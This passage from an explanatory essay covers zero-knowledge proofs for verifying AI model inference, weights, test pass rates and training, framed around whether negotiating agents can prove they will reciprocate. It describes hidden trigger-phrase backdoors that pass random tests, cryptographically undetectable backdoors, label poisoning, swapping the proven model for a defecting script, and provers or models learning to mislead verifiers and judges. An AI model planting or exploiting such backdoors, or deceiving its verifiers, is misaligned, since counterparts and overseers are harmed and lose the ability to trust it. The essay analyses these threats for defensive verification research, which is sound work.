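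The verifier must keep the random numbers secret until the prover has made its claim. A prover who knew they would be 2 and 3 could claim an incorrect second row of (46, 48) and still pass, because 46·2 + 48·3 is also 236.

Freivalds's check requires the verifier to read A and B, but the weights in B are secret. The sumcheck protocol, devised around 1990, solves this by reducing a claim about whole matrices to a claim about a single number from each.

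Sumcheck also begins with random numbers. If the verifier picks r for the rows, the first row is multiplied by 1 − r and the second by r, and the results are added. The columns work the same way. With 2 for the rows and 3 for the columns, the rows of the true product combine to −1·(19, 22) + 2·(43, 50) = (67, 78), and the columns then give −2·67 + 3·78 = 100. The false product gives 106.

The prover now has to show that A and B lead to the same number. Combining the rows of A gives (5, 6), combining the columns of B gives (8, 10), and 5·8 + 6·10 is indeed 100. In a real layer, this sum has thousands of terms. The rest of the protocol avoids making the verifier add them up:

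1. The prover replaces (5, 6) with the line 5 + t, which equals 5 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1. It replaces (8, 10) with 8 + 2t in the same way.
2. It multiplies the lines to get g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t², and sends the verifier the numbers 40, 18 and 2.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks a random t, for example 4, and works out that g(4) = 144.
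5. The prover states that the two lines have the values 9 and 16 at t = 4, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

A prover defending the false value 106 would have to send a different formula, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two values of t, so checking at a random t detects the false value with probability at least 1 − 2/p.

Each round halves the number of terms in the sum. The main model in *Sable* has a width of 5,120, so a sum of that many terms takes 13 rounds. The prover sends three numbers per round, 39 in total, in place of a weight matrix with 26 million entries. The random numbers in these rounds come from an extended number system with about 2^124 elements, so the chance that a false claim passes all 13 rounds is below 2^−119.

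Two claims remain, that the line from A has the value 9 and that the line from B has the value 16. The second claim is about the weights, so the prover has to show that 16 matches the commitment. Multiplying the two numbers in the list (8, 10) by 1 − 4 and 4 and adding the results gives −3·8 + 4·10 = 16. Applying the same kind of combination to the Reed–Solomon encoding of a long list produces the encoding of a list half as long. The prover commits to each shorter list in turn, and the verifier makes random spot checks to confirm that each list follows from the last. This repeats until the list is short enough for the prover to send in full.

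The 9 is about the numbers that entered the layer, which the previous layer produced. The prover therefore repeats the procedure on the previous layer, and so on back to the input, which the verifier knows.

### Looking up the other steps

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a transformer also has to round numbers, calculate exponentials and find the largest score. For these steps, the prover looks up the answers in a public table and proves that every answer came from it.

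In *Sable*, the prover uses lookup tables to compute softmax, the function that decides how much attention a model pays to each earlier token. If a token's score is d below the highest, its weight is proportional to e^−d. The first table holds these values multiplied by 1,024 and rounded. Suppose three tokens have scores 0, 1 and 2 below the highest. The prover looks up 1,024, 377 and 139, and dividing each by their sum, 1,540, gives the tokens 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent of the attention. A second table helps with the division.

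The verifier can't inspect hundreds of billions of lookups one by one, so it checks them all with one equation. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 3. The prover announces how often it used each entry, and the verifier picks a random number Z and checks that

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side has one term per lookup and the right side one term per table entry. If the prover had used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(Z − 5), and no term on the right could match it except by chance. Another version of sumcheck handles the addition, so the verifier never sees the individual lookups.

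Here too, wrapping around can let a false proof pass. If a prover uses the same false value, such as 5, exactly p times, its terms add up to p/(Z − 5), which is 0 modulo p. A long proof in *Sable* makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so a prover could do this in practice. To prevent it, the system splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, about half of p, and checks each group separately.

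The prover also uses tables to show that one number is at least as large as another. If the model always outputs the token with the highest score, the prover subtracts every other token's score from the highest and shows that each difference is in a table of non-negative numbers. The same idea applies to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The prover must show that the model used the right subnetworks, because otherwise the prover could pick whichever ones led to a convenient answer.

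### Hiding the numbers and removing the conversation

These checks leak information about the weights. In the worked example, the prover revealed that the first number in the combined row of A times the first number in the combined column of B is 40. Many such proofs would reveal progressively more about the weights.

The prover can hide the coefficients of g with a random mask. Before the sumcheck, it commits to a random formula such as m(t) = 7 + 3t + 5t² and announces that m(0) + m(1) = 22. The verifier picks a random number, for example 2, and they run the sumcheck on g + 2m instead of g. The prover sends 54 + 24t + 12t², and the verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 144, which is the claimed sum of g, 100, plus 2·22. Any other g with the same sum could have produced the same message with a different mask, so the verifier learns only g's sum.

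The final values, such as the 9 and the 16, also need masks. The prover pads the weights with random numbers before encoding them, so the few places the verifier sees look random. Each proof uses up some of this padding, which limits how many requests one commitment can cover. Masking can add little work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to a family of hash-based proof systems and increases the prover's work by about 3 percent.

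In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends random numbers throughout. A single proof in *Sable* needs about a million of them, and an agent can't carry out a million-step exchange for every message. The Fiat–Shamir transform, from 1986, removes the exchange by having the prover compute each random number itself, as a hash of the statement and everything it has sent so far. The verifier later recomputes the hashes. A prover who changed a claimed product to suit the numbers 2 and 3 would also change the hash, and therefore the numbers.

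The hash must cover everything the random numbers are used to test. For example, if a designer leaves out the weight commitment, a cheater can compute the random numbers first and then adjust the commitment to fit them.

Fiat–Shamir also lets a cheater retry in private. In a live exchange, the verifier sees each failed attempt, but here the prover can keep altering its messages until the hash gives a number that lets a false proof pass. The soundness error therefore grows in proportion to the number of hashes the cheater can compute. *Sable* has an error of 2^−103 per attempt, so a cheater who computes 2^60 hashes (about a billion billion) succeeds with a probability of at most 2^−43, or about one in nine trillion.

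### What FlashProve proves

Most earlier systems handled much smaller models. The only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. *Sable* compares several systems:

| System | Largest model proved | Commitments rely on | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | Elliptic curves | Yes |
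| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion weights | Elliptic curves | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, 16 billion per token | Hash functions | Yes |
| *Sable* (2026) | 32 billion weights | Hash functions | No |

zkLLM already combined sumcheck for the matrix products with table lookups for the other steps, and added a special protocol for attention. It took under 15 minutes to prove one run of its largest model. Neither zkLLM nor zkGPT specified an exact integer version of the model that a company would serve, so their proofs concern approximations of it.

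A FlashProve proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens. By default it proves only that a particular next token is the one the integer model scores highest after that window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices of tokens, and it accepts a reply that the owner has cut short as complete. Making a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, but anyone can check one on an ordinary processor in about 20 seconds.

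Checking a single token suits a game with two moves. The context window could contain the rules, the counterpart's message and a request to answer A or B, and the proof would then cover the move itself. The answer involves no random choice, and because it is one token long, it can't be cut short.

The default check works badly for an agent that reasons before it moves. If the window contains the agent's reasoning, the proof shows which move follows from that text, but not that the model wrote it. An owner could insert a paragraph that ends with "so I will cooperate", and the model would very likely cooperate. A counterpart would need a proof that covers every token of the reasoning. *Sable* provides this for up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices and the end of the reply, but it doesn't hide the weights.

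The second premise therefore holds today for a fixed public architecture and a short exchange, as long as the owner committed to the weights before it knew the question. No system in the table yet both hides the weights of a very large model and proves a long reply exactly.

### What soundness depends on

A cheater who could break the hash function could open one commitment with two sets of weights. FlashProve and *Sable* depend on standard hash functions, which nobody has a practical way to break. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic expects this design to withstand quantum computers and that Starknet, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, uses the same family of proofs.

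zkLLM and zkGPT rely on elliptic curves instead, which a large quantum computer could break. For cooperation in a single game, a distant threat of this kind matters little to the verifier, because a forgery in ten years can't change a move that it has already made. Some elliptic-curve systems also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from a secret and then destroys the secret. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes a system for proving inference that doesn't need this step.

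Researchers may find weaknesses in hash functions or elliptic curves that look safe today, so an agent relying on proofs should be able to switch to a different proof system quickly.

Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually also assume that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real function is. In 2025, the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this gap can matter in practice. For a standard type of proof system, they built a computation that let a cheater prove a false result, whichever hash function the system used. The computation evaluates the hash function itself, so it can anticipate the random numbers meant to test it.

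This attack requires a specially built computation, and an ordinary transformer isn't one. But the owner of a secret model chooses its weights, and weights can make a network compute many different things. A verifier should therefore want an argument that no choice of weights could make the network evaluate the hash function used in the proof. One common safeguard is a hash function too complicated for the permitted computation to evaluate.

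The code can also be wrong even if the mathematics is right. During the development of *Sable*, a random search showed that an early version of one rounding check accepted false values because numbers could wrap around. Adding a range check fixed the error. An attacker who found such an error first could have forged proofs without breaking any cryptography.

FlashProve's developers tried to rule out errors of this kind by proving that the protocol has completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof system. They did this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Constantin says one reason was that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system and people find it hard to audit Claude's choices.

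The Lean proofs cover the protocol, but the verifier normally used is written in C++. To narrow this gap, the developers also wrote a slower verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, and an agent with a lot at stake could run the slower one. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so a person still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

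This reading matters because a computer can check a proof of the wrong theorem just as easily as a proof of the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians, argues that Lean code is valuable evidence, but that readers need to test it first if an AI wrote it. Lean has also had a bug in the part that checks proofs.

The program that makes FlashProve's proofs has not been verified in Lean. This doesn't weaken soundness, because a correct verifier rejects false statements whatever software the prover used. The risk is to the owner, because a faulty prover could reuse or skip a random mask and so reveal something about the weights in a proof that the verifier accepts.

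## Which properties of hidden weights can be proved

The third premise is that some provable statement about a model's weights implies that the model will reciprocate. A proof of inference covers only one run of the model, but the other agent needs to know how the model will treat it. Property proofs can cover more than one run, though they become harder to make as they cover more runs.

The table sorts the available statements roughly from easiest to hardest. In each, the prover shows that it knows weights W that match a public weight commitment C and meet a further condition. As before, F(W, x) is the integer model's output on input x.

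| Kind of statement | Condition on W | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | The same W also matches another commitment, C′ | The weights alone |
| Listed outputs | F(W, x₁) = y₁, …, F(W, xₙ) = yₙ | n runs |
| Pass rate | F(W, x) is a passing answer for at least a share θ of n test inputs | n runs and a count |
| Region | F(W, x) has property P for every x in a region R | Every possible input in R |
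| Training | W = Train(W₀, D, r), for starting weights W₀, data D and random numbers r | Every training step |

### Identical weights

The simplest property to prove is that two agents present the same weights. This needs no new proof, because a weight commitment is binding, so matching commitments mean matching weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a system that puts a hash of the weights in every proof, so a user can compare hashes to check that two proofs concern the same model.

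A provider may make a separate commitment for each customer, so that outsiders can't tell which customers share a model. These commitments look unrelated because their random strings differ, but the provider can still prove that they match. The verifier picks a random number r, and the provider uses it to combine each list of weights into one number. The list (3, 5) gives 3(1 − r) + 5r = 3 + 2r, and the list (3, 6) gives 3(1 − r) + 6r = 3 + 3r, which agree only at r = 0. For two different lists of 400 billion weights, the chance of agreement is below 2^−118 in a number system as large as Sable's. The provider masks the results, so the verifier learns only that they agree.

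A proof that two agents have the same weights can imply reciprocation. If two copies of one model get the same input and choose without randomness, they make the same move. They either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so an agent that cooperates can count on its counterpart to do the same. This works like CliqueBot but doesn't require readable code, and it is just as narrow. The inputs must match, including any private instructions, so the guarantee no longer holds if one copy is prompted as the buyer and the other as the seller.

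A looser proof allows small differences from a public model. Many companies adapt public models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of extra weights called an adapter. *ZKLoRA*, by Roy, Potash and Villagra, describes a way for an adapter's owner to prove that the hidden adapter works with a named base model. Checking the proof takes one to two seconds for each part of the adapter. A counterpart would learn which family the model belongs to, but this is weak evidence about the moves it will make, since companies use adapters to change how a model behaves.

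### Stated outputs on listed inputs

To prove that a model gives certain outputs on a list of inputs, the prover commits to the model's weights once and proves each inference against that commitment. Proofs of inference are now fast for some models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system from the vendor Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one GPU.

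How much a counterpart learns from a proof about a list of inputs depends on how many inputs the model could receive in real play. In an open conversation, the list can cover only a tiny fraction of them, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token messages.

An owner can simplify the problem by restricting what the model sees. Suppose the model always receives one of two fixed texts, telling it either that the counterpart's proofs passed or that they failed. Its policy then consists of two outputs, and the owner can use two one-token proofs to show that it answers "cooperate" to the first text and "defect" to the second. This rules out unconditional cooperators as well as defectors, so it gives the counterpart the strongest assurance in the earlier example of a mixed population.

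The third premise therefore holds for a model that chooses between two fixed inputs, but a two-line program could do the same job. A language model is useful because it can read a contract or weigh an unusual request, and every extra detail it reads multiplies the number of possible inputs. Twenty price levels, five contract types and two proof results give 200 inputs, which is still manageable, but one paragraph of free text gives too many to list.

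### Pass rates on a test

If there are too many inputs to list, a counterpart can test a sample of them. South and colleagues use the ezkl system to prove a model's answer to each test case, then combine the proofs into a verifiable evaluation. The owner can publish all the individual proofs along with the answers. Anyone can then compute the score or search the answers for other problems, such as bias, but a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. Or the owner can make one more proof that all the individual proofs are valid, that they concern the same weights and that the score is correct. This keeps the answers secret but takes more computation.

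The full set of proofs for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits took up less than 100 megabytes. South and colleagues also tried the method on small language models, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the largest model ezkl handled there at about 250,000 weights.

*zkLLMPoT* extends the idea to models with up to 13 billion weights. The auditor fixes a scoring rule, the owner commits to the weights, and then the auditor chooses the test texts, so the owner can't train the model on them. The score can measure how well the model predicts a text, how differently it treats two groups of people, or how strongly it favors refusing a harmful request. An auditor could write game scenarios and score the probability of the answer "cooperate" in the same way.

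A proof about one text of 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of each operation on made-up numbers, so a complete proof may take longer. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

Suppose an auditor draws 300 random scenarios in which the model should cooperate, and it never defects. If its true defection rate were 1 percent, the probability that it cooperated in all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. At higher rates the probability would be lower. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model defects less than 1 percent of the time. A single defection would raise this limit to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take 2,995 scenarios without a defection.

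Under the standard payoffs, a 1 percent limit is stricter than necessary. If both models defect 1 percent of the time, each averages 2.99, compared with 3 if both always cooperate. At 131 seconds per scenario, the test would take one GPU about 11 hours, though an owner could reuse the result for every counterpart. Showing that the model also defects against defectors would require another set of scenarios.

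The confidence level assumes that the owner takes the test only once. A model that defects 2 percent of the time passes about once in 430 tries, so an owner who could keep registering slightly different models and retaking the test would eventually pass. A registry would therefore have to publish failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The bound also assumes that real play looks like the test, which is a much bigger problem. Suppose an owner trains a model to defect whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. Random scenarios will almost never include the phrase, so the model passes, and the owner's ally can then use the phrase to make the model defect. The defection rate on the test distribution is below 1 percent, but the counterpart cares about the rate in its own game, where the other side chooses the inputs.

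Scoring is harder when the answer isn't a single move. A program can easily check whether two tokens match, but not whether a draft contract is fair. South and colleagues point out that even a coding test needs its own proof of the scoring step. If another language model graded the contracts, the proof would also have to cover that model's run, and the score would be no more reliable than that model's judgment.

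### Every input in a region

A proof that covers every input rules out a hidden trigger phrase. Such proofs exist for small networks, but they have to hold for inputs that nobody has run.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) proves that a model's decision about a customer doesn't depend on a sensitive feature such as race. For each possible value of the sensitive feature, the method measures how far the customer's other details could change before the decision would change. The smallest of these distances is the certificate. The model's owner can prove that the certificate is correct without revealing the weights. On a standard dataset of German customers, this took about 1.17 minutes per person, and the certificate was 43.5 kilobytes.

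An agent could use the same method to check that its counterpart doesn't single it out. With company identity as the sensitive feature, a certificate would show that the counterpart's model makes the same move whichever company it deals with, ruling out triggers based on a company's name.

*FairProof* works with networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron is either on or off, and knowing which neurons are on reduces the network to linear arithmetic. But the number of on-off patterns can be enormous. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a forbidden output somewhere in a region of inputs is NP-complete. A forbidden output is quick to check once found, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast for every network, although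 NP-completeness alone doesn't prove that none exists.

Proving that no forbidden output exists is also difficult because a zero-knowledge proof needs secret evidence that a computer can check quickly. One bad input is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but there may be no short evidence that it is safe. In 2022, Ning Luo and colleagues showed how to prove in zero knowledge that a logical formula has no solution. The prover's evidence is a chain of logical steps that ends in a contradiction, and for some formulas even the shortest chain is far too long to use.

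Faster methods give up on exact answers and calculate a safe bound instead. Suppose x, between 0 and 1, measures how far an offer is from a reference offer, and a tiny network defects if

g(x) = max(0, 4x − 1) − 2x − 1.5

is above zero. The neuron's input, z = 4x − 1, ranges from −1 to 3. The straight line 0.75(z + 1) equals max(0, z) at both ends of that range and is above it in between. Replacing max(0, 4x − 1) with the line gives 3x, so g(x) is at most 3x − 2x − 1.5 = x − 1.5. This is never more than −0.5, so the network cooperates on every offer in the range. The verifier checks the line at two points and doesn't need to try any offers.

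However, a safe network can fail the check. If a network has two identical neurons that each compute max(0, 4x − 1), and it subtracts one from the other and then subtracts 0.1, its output is always −0.1, so it never defects. But a method that bounds each neuron separately may use an upper bound of 3x for the first and a lower bound of 4x − 1 for the second. The resulting upper bound on the output is 0.9 − x, which is above zero for most offers, so the method can't certify the network.

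Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, turned this approach into a proof system called PANDA. The owner does the slow part, searching for good lines, outside the proof and then proves only that the lines are valid. For networks that use smooth curves in place of ReLU, checking four points per line is enough. They proved that small changes to an image wouldn't change the answer of a network with 2.9 million weights. Making a proof took 226 to 334 seconds on one processor core, and checking it took 10 to 14 seconds. They report that *FairProof* could handle only about 100 weights.

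Zhong and colleagues measured these times without the masks that hide the weights, and they expect the masks to add only a small constant factor. The certificate covers the integer model, and they measured the difference that rounding makes but didn't prove a limit on it. Azkaban, another recent system, accounts for rounding, but it is slower and its proofs are much larger.

Llama 4 Maverick has about 140,000 times as many weights as the largest network in these tests. Its inputs are also a problem, because these certificates cover a small box around a point, such as an image in which every pixel may change slightly. Two sentences with the same meaning can be far apart in the input space, and most points near a sentence don't correspond to any text. A counterpart cares about every message that somebody could send, and those messages don't form a box.

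An owner could have a small network make the final move and certify that network over its whole input range. PANDA took 37 seconds to certify a network that chooses safe actions for a simulated lunar lander. But if a language model reads the conversation and passes a few numbers to the small network, the certificate doesn't cover how the language model chose them.

### A stated training procedure

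An owner can prove how a model was trained instead of what it does. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the owner commits to the data and the starting weights, then proves that each training step followed the stated method. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this for an image network with 10 million weights. After each step, the owner combines the new proof with the earlier ones, so the final proof takes about 0.1 seconds to check however long the training was. Generating the proofs took 22 minutes per step, so 10,000 steps would take about five months.

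Training only a small adapter takes much less work than training a whole model. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of this training for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slowest rate, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one GPU.

Nobody has proved the full training of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan for it in June 2026. A developer would commit to its method, data and starting weights in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results while training. Devices on the network would record what the training computers send one another, so that the developer couldn't invent a training run afterwards. An auditor would later pick training steps at random, and values at random within those steps, and the developer would prove that those values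 are correct.

The sampling works like the test of 300 scenarios. If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, a random check of 4,605 of them has at most about a 10^−20 chance of missing every error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a first working version would take about three years. They also list thirteen open problems.

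The plan would let a developer prove how much computation it used, what kinds of training it ran, or what share of its data a public filter had flagged. The plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after the main training run. This is a serious gap for cooperation, because developers use this stage to shape how a model behaves toward others.

Even a complete proof of training is little help in predicting whether a model will reciprocate unless somebody knows how that kind of training affects behavior. In the similarity experiments described earlier, one training method usually led to partial cooperation, so a counterpart could treat a proof of that method as good evidence. The proof would only show that the experiments, which supply the evidence, are relevant to the model.

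Proofs of training are better at ruling out particular causes of bad behavior. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the owner first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of almost any calculation on the committed data and weights. A counterpart could ask how many training examples mention its name, and if none do, the owner could prove it.

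### Behavior designed to escape detection

An owner who deliberately plants a hidden behavior, called a backdoor, can defeat many of these checks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs, but the company keeps a secret key that it can use to change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

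Assuming that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). An efficient tester who can only query the model, and who lacks the backdoor's key, cannot find even one input on which it differs from the original. No practical number of proofs about the model's outputs on listed inputs or its pass rates on tests would therefore reveal such a backdoor.

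The other result applies only to certain simple learning methods, but it holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The trainer plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in the stated method, and no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. This doesn't show that every large language model could hide a backdoor from someone with its weights.

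The second result also limits proofs about regions. Suppose that a training method produces a robust model, meaning that no small change to an input affects its answer, and that no efficient test can distinguish this model from one with a backdoor. An efficient certification method must then certify both models or neither, since otherwise it would distinguish them. The backdoored model isn't robust, so a sound method must refuse both. A valid certificate for a region does rule out any working backdoor within it, but an honest owner may be unable to produce such a certificate.

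An honest owner knows how the model was trained, while an inspector doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using verified training to prevent backdoors. Their second kind of backdoor depends on tampered random numbers, so the verifier could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them together. They consider this a solution only when the customer has chosen the training method and just needs someone to run it. An owner who also chooses the method and data, as the developer of a secret model does, has many other ways to plant a behavior.

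*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on backdoors planted through training labels. An attacker can plant a rule, such as "misbehave if the message is in a certain style", by labeling the training examples according to the rule. If this works, the training process has learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labeled examples of the same kind could run the same process and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

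Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was easy to learn from examples, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This helps an auditor more than a counterpart, because Kaneko's defender has the weights and examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the behavior, while the counterpart of a secret model has neither. The argument also doesn't cover rules introduced through tampered random numbers, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs designed around the secret rule. A proof of training with trusted random numbers would rule out the first two, but a developer who chooses its own data could still use the third.

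### Why "will reciprocate" has no accepted formal statement

A proof system can only prove a condition that a computer can check from the weights, inputs and outputs. It is hard to express "is cooperative" or "will reciprocate" as such a condition.

No model can guarantee, for every possible counterpart, that it cooperates if and only if the counterpart does. A counterpart could run the model on the counterpart's own description and then do the opposite of what the model does, so their choices would never match. Such a counterpart would need the model's weights, but a condition that covers every possible counterpart has to include it.

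Weaker conditions are possible but don't capture what people mean by reciprocity. One is that the model never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot meets this condition, but so does a program that always defects. Another option is to require that the model cooperate with anyone who proves a certain fact φ. This is precise, but whether it amounts to reciprocity depends on φ. If φ itself requires cooperating with anyone who proves φ, the definition is circular, and it has to be revised to remove the circularity without letting defectors qualify.

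Outside simple games, it is also unclear which actions count as cooperating. A negotiator that keeps its lowest price secret may be defecting or just negotiating. An agent that shares a customer's data with its counterpart may be cooperating with the counterpart and betraying the customer. People settle such questions case by case, and no formula gives the same answers. Researchers could define cooperation as whatever a judge model approves, and an owner could prove that the judge approved certain outputs. But the counterpart would have to rely on the judge, and a model could learn to win the judge's approval without cooperating.

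For these reasons, the third premise holds only in restricted settings. Copies of one model can rely on each other when they get the same input, and an owner can prove a model's complete policy if the model has only a short list of possible inputs. In an open conversation, an agent can get strong statistical evidence about another model's ordinary behavior, but it can't yet get proof that the model never behaves differently.

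### Verifiers that learn from examples

Neural interactive proofs are meant to work without a formal definition of a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) studies a weak but trusted model, the verifier, that questions a stronger, untrusted model, the prover. The verifier learns from labeled examples how to question the prover and when to believe it.

Hammond and Adam-Day treat this as a game in which the verifier loses when it gives a wrong verdict and the prover tries to make the verifier accept, even when it shouldn't. They prove that, for any task that has a valid proof system, the verifier's best strategies in this game correspond to valid proof systems. However, the result requires the verifier to do well in the worst case, and ordinary training improves its average performance.

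In the main experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a program did what a written description asked for. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Questioning the prover improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11 percent compared with a verifier trained to work alone. Under a different training method, the verifier working alone became much more accurate, while the setups with a prover became only slightly more or less accurate. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

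They also designed a version meant to keep the verifier from learning anything except the answer. An additional model tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover, and training rewards the prover for conversations that are easy to imitate. In a small experiment with a puzzle about networks of points, increasing this reward tended to reduce the leak of extra information but didn't eliminate it.

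An agent could use this approach to judge its counterpart. It would train on many models that people had already observed and labeled by whether they reciprocated, and learn which questions distinguish the two groups. The counterpart could attach a proof of inference to each answer, so that it couldn't have a friendlier model answer instead.

The verifier wouldn't need to be especially accurate because, as with a crude proof, the counterpart has no incentive to deceive in a single game with the standard payoffs if it would succeed less than half the time. The conversation is live, so a counterpart without a copy of the verifier also can't practice in private until it finds a convincing lie. But the success rate that matters is the best liar's, and the verifier's average accuracy on ordinary programs is weak evidence of that.

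The labels are the other weak point. If a model has a backdoor, labelers will see it reciprocate and mark it as safe, and the verifier will learn to trust models like it. Training also teaches the prover to mislead the verifier, and Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this could produce models that are better at manipulating people. They warn that the current method doesn't guarantee safety.

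## Whether the proven model is the agent that acts

The fourth premise is that the model an owner proves facts about is the one that makes the move. This matters because a counterpart's payoff depends on what the agent does.

### A true proof and a different move

Suppose two companies can each share their test results with the other, with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The first company commits to a model's weights and proves the model's complete policy, which is to answer "share" if told that the counterpart's proofs passed and "withhold" if told that they failed. The second company's agent checks the proofs and shares its results. The first company then ignores its model and uses a one-line script to withhold its own results. The first company gets 5 and the second gets 0, although everything proved about the model was true.

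The proofs stay valid because they don't concern the decision. A proof of inference shows that the prover holds weights and intermediate numbers that fit the weight commitment, the input and the output. Song points out that it doesn't show which processor did what. Customers who buy answers lose little by this, because producing those numbers afterwards takes a provider at least as much work as honest service.

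A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has a different motive. If each payoff point is worth a dollar, defecting against a cooperator earns $2 more than cooperating. Running a model with 32 billion weights on 4,096 tokens costs about 0.15 cents at the prices in *Sable*, so the owner can afford to run the proven model and ignore its answer.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the owner did the computation that the declared architecture implies. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that an owner can choose hidden weights that make a large declared model equivalent to a much smaller one, and then run only the smaller one. The declared size of a secret model is therefore not a reason for a counterpart to trust it.

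### Attaching the proof to the move

To prevent swapping, the two companies can agree that a move counts only if it comes with a proof of inference under the same weight commitment as the earlier proofs. The proven policy allows only one answer to each text, so the owner can't make a valid proof for any other answer. The script's message would arrive without a proof, so a program holding both companies' files could refuse to release anything in return.

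This rule also helps when the owner is honest. Anthropic notes that a routing service may secretly substitute another model, or an attacker may tamper with the output. Pogorelec observes that an outside evaluator can't normally confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider serves. If the test report and the move refer to the same weight commitment, they concern the same weights.

Proofs take time to make, so an agent may have to act before it sees one. In Song's system, FlashProve-Next, the owner makes the proof in the background after the reply. Gong and colleagues describe services that prove only the replies an auditor selects. The counterpart then has to rely on a penalty. If an auditor checks a share a of all moves and fines an owner f for each checked move the owner can't prove, defecting on a cooperator earns 5 − af on average. This is less than the 3 earned from mutual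 cooperation only if af is above 2, so an auditor who checks one move in ten must fine more than 20.

The proof covers the word "share" but not the file that the company sends. The company could publish a hash of its results before the game, and the program holding the files could check that the file matches the hash. This would stop the company from sending a different file, but not from inventing the results. Proofs work best when the move is a message, such as a bid or a payment instruction.

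Attaching a proof to the move also doesn't restrict the owner's other agents. Two sellers might prove that their agents won't undercut each other, and one of them could then open another shop under a different name. A proof that one computation happened doesn't show that no others did. Constantin suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. The regulators would also need a complete list of the chips and a record of everything each one ran.

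A counterpart without such powers can choose what it puts at risk. If an account pays out only on instructions with a valid proof, the owner's other agents can't use it. But once one agent has received a shared dataset, any of the owner's systems can use it, and only a contract or a law that binds the owner can cover those systems. Trusted hardware, which attests to the program it runs, could identify the acting agent but can't cover the owner's other systems either.

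### Old and borrowed proofs

If a model always receives one of two fixed texts, a proof of its answer stays valid indefinitely, so the owner could keep an old proof and present it after switching to another model.

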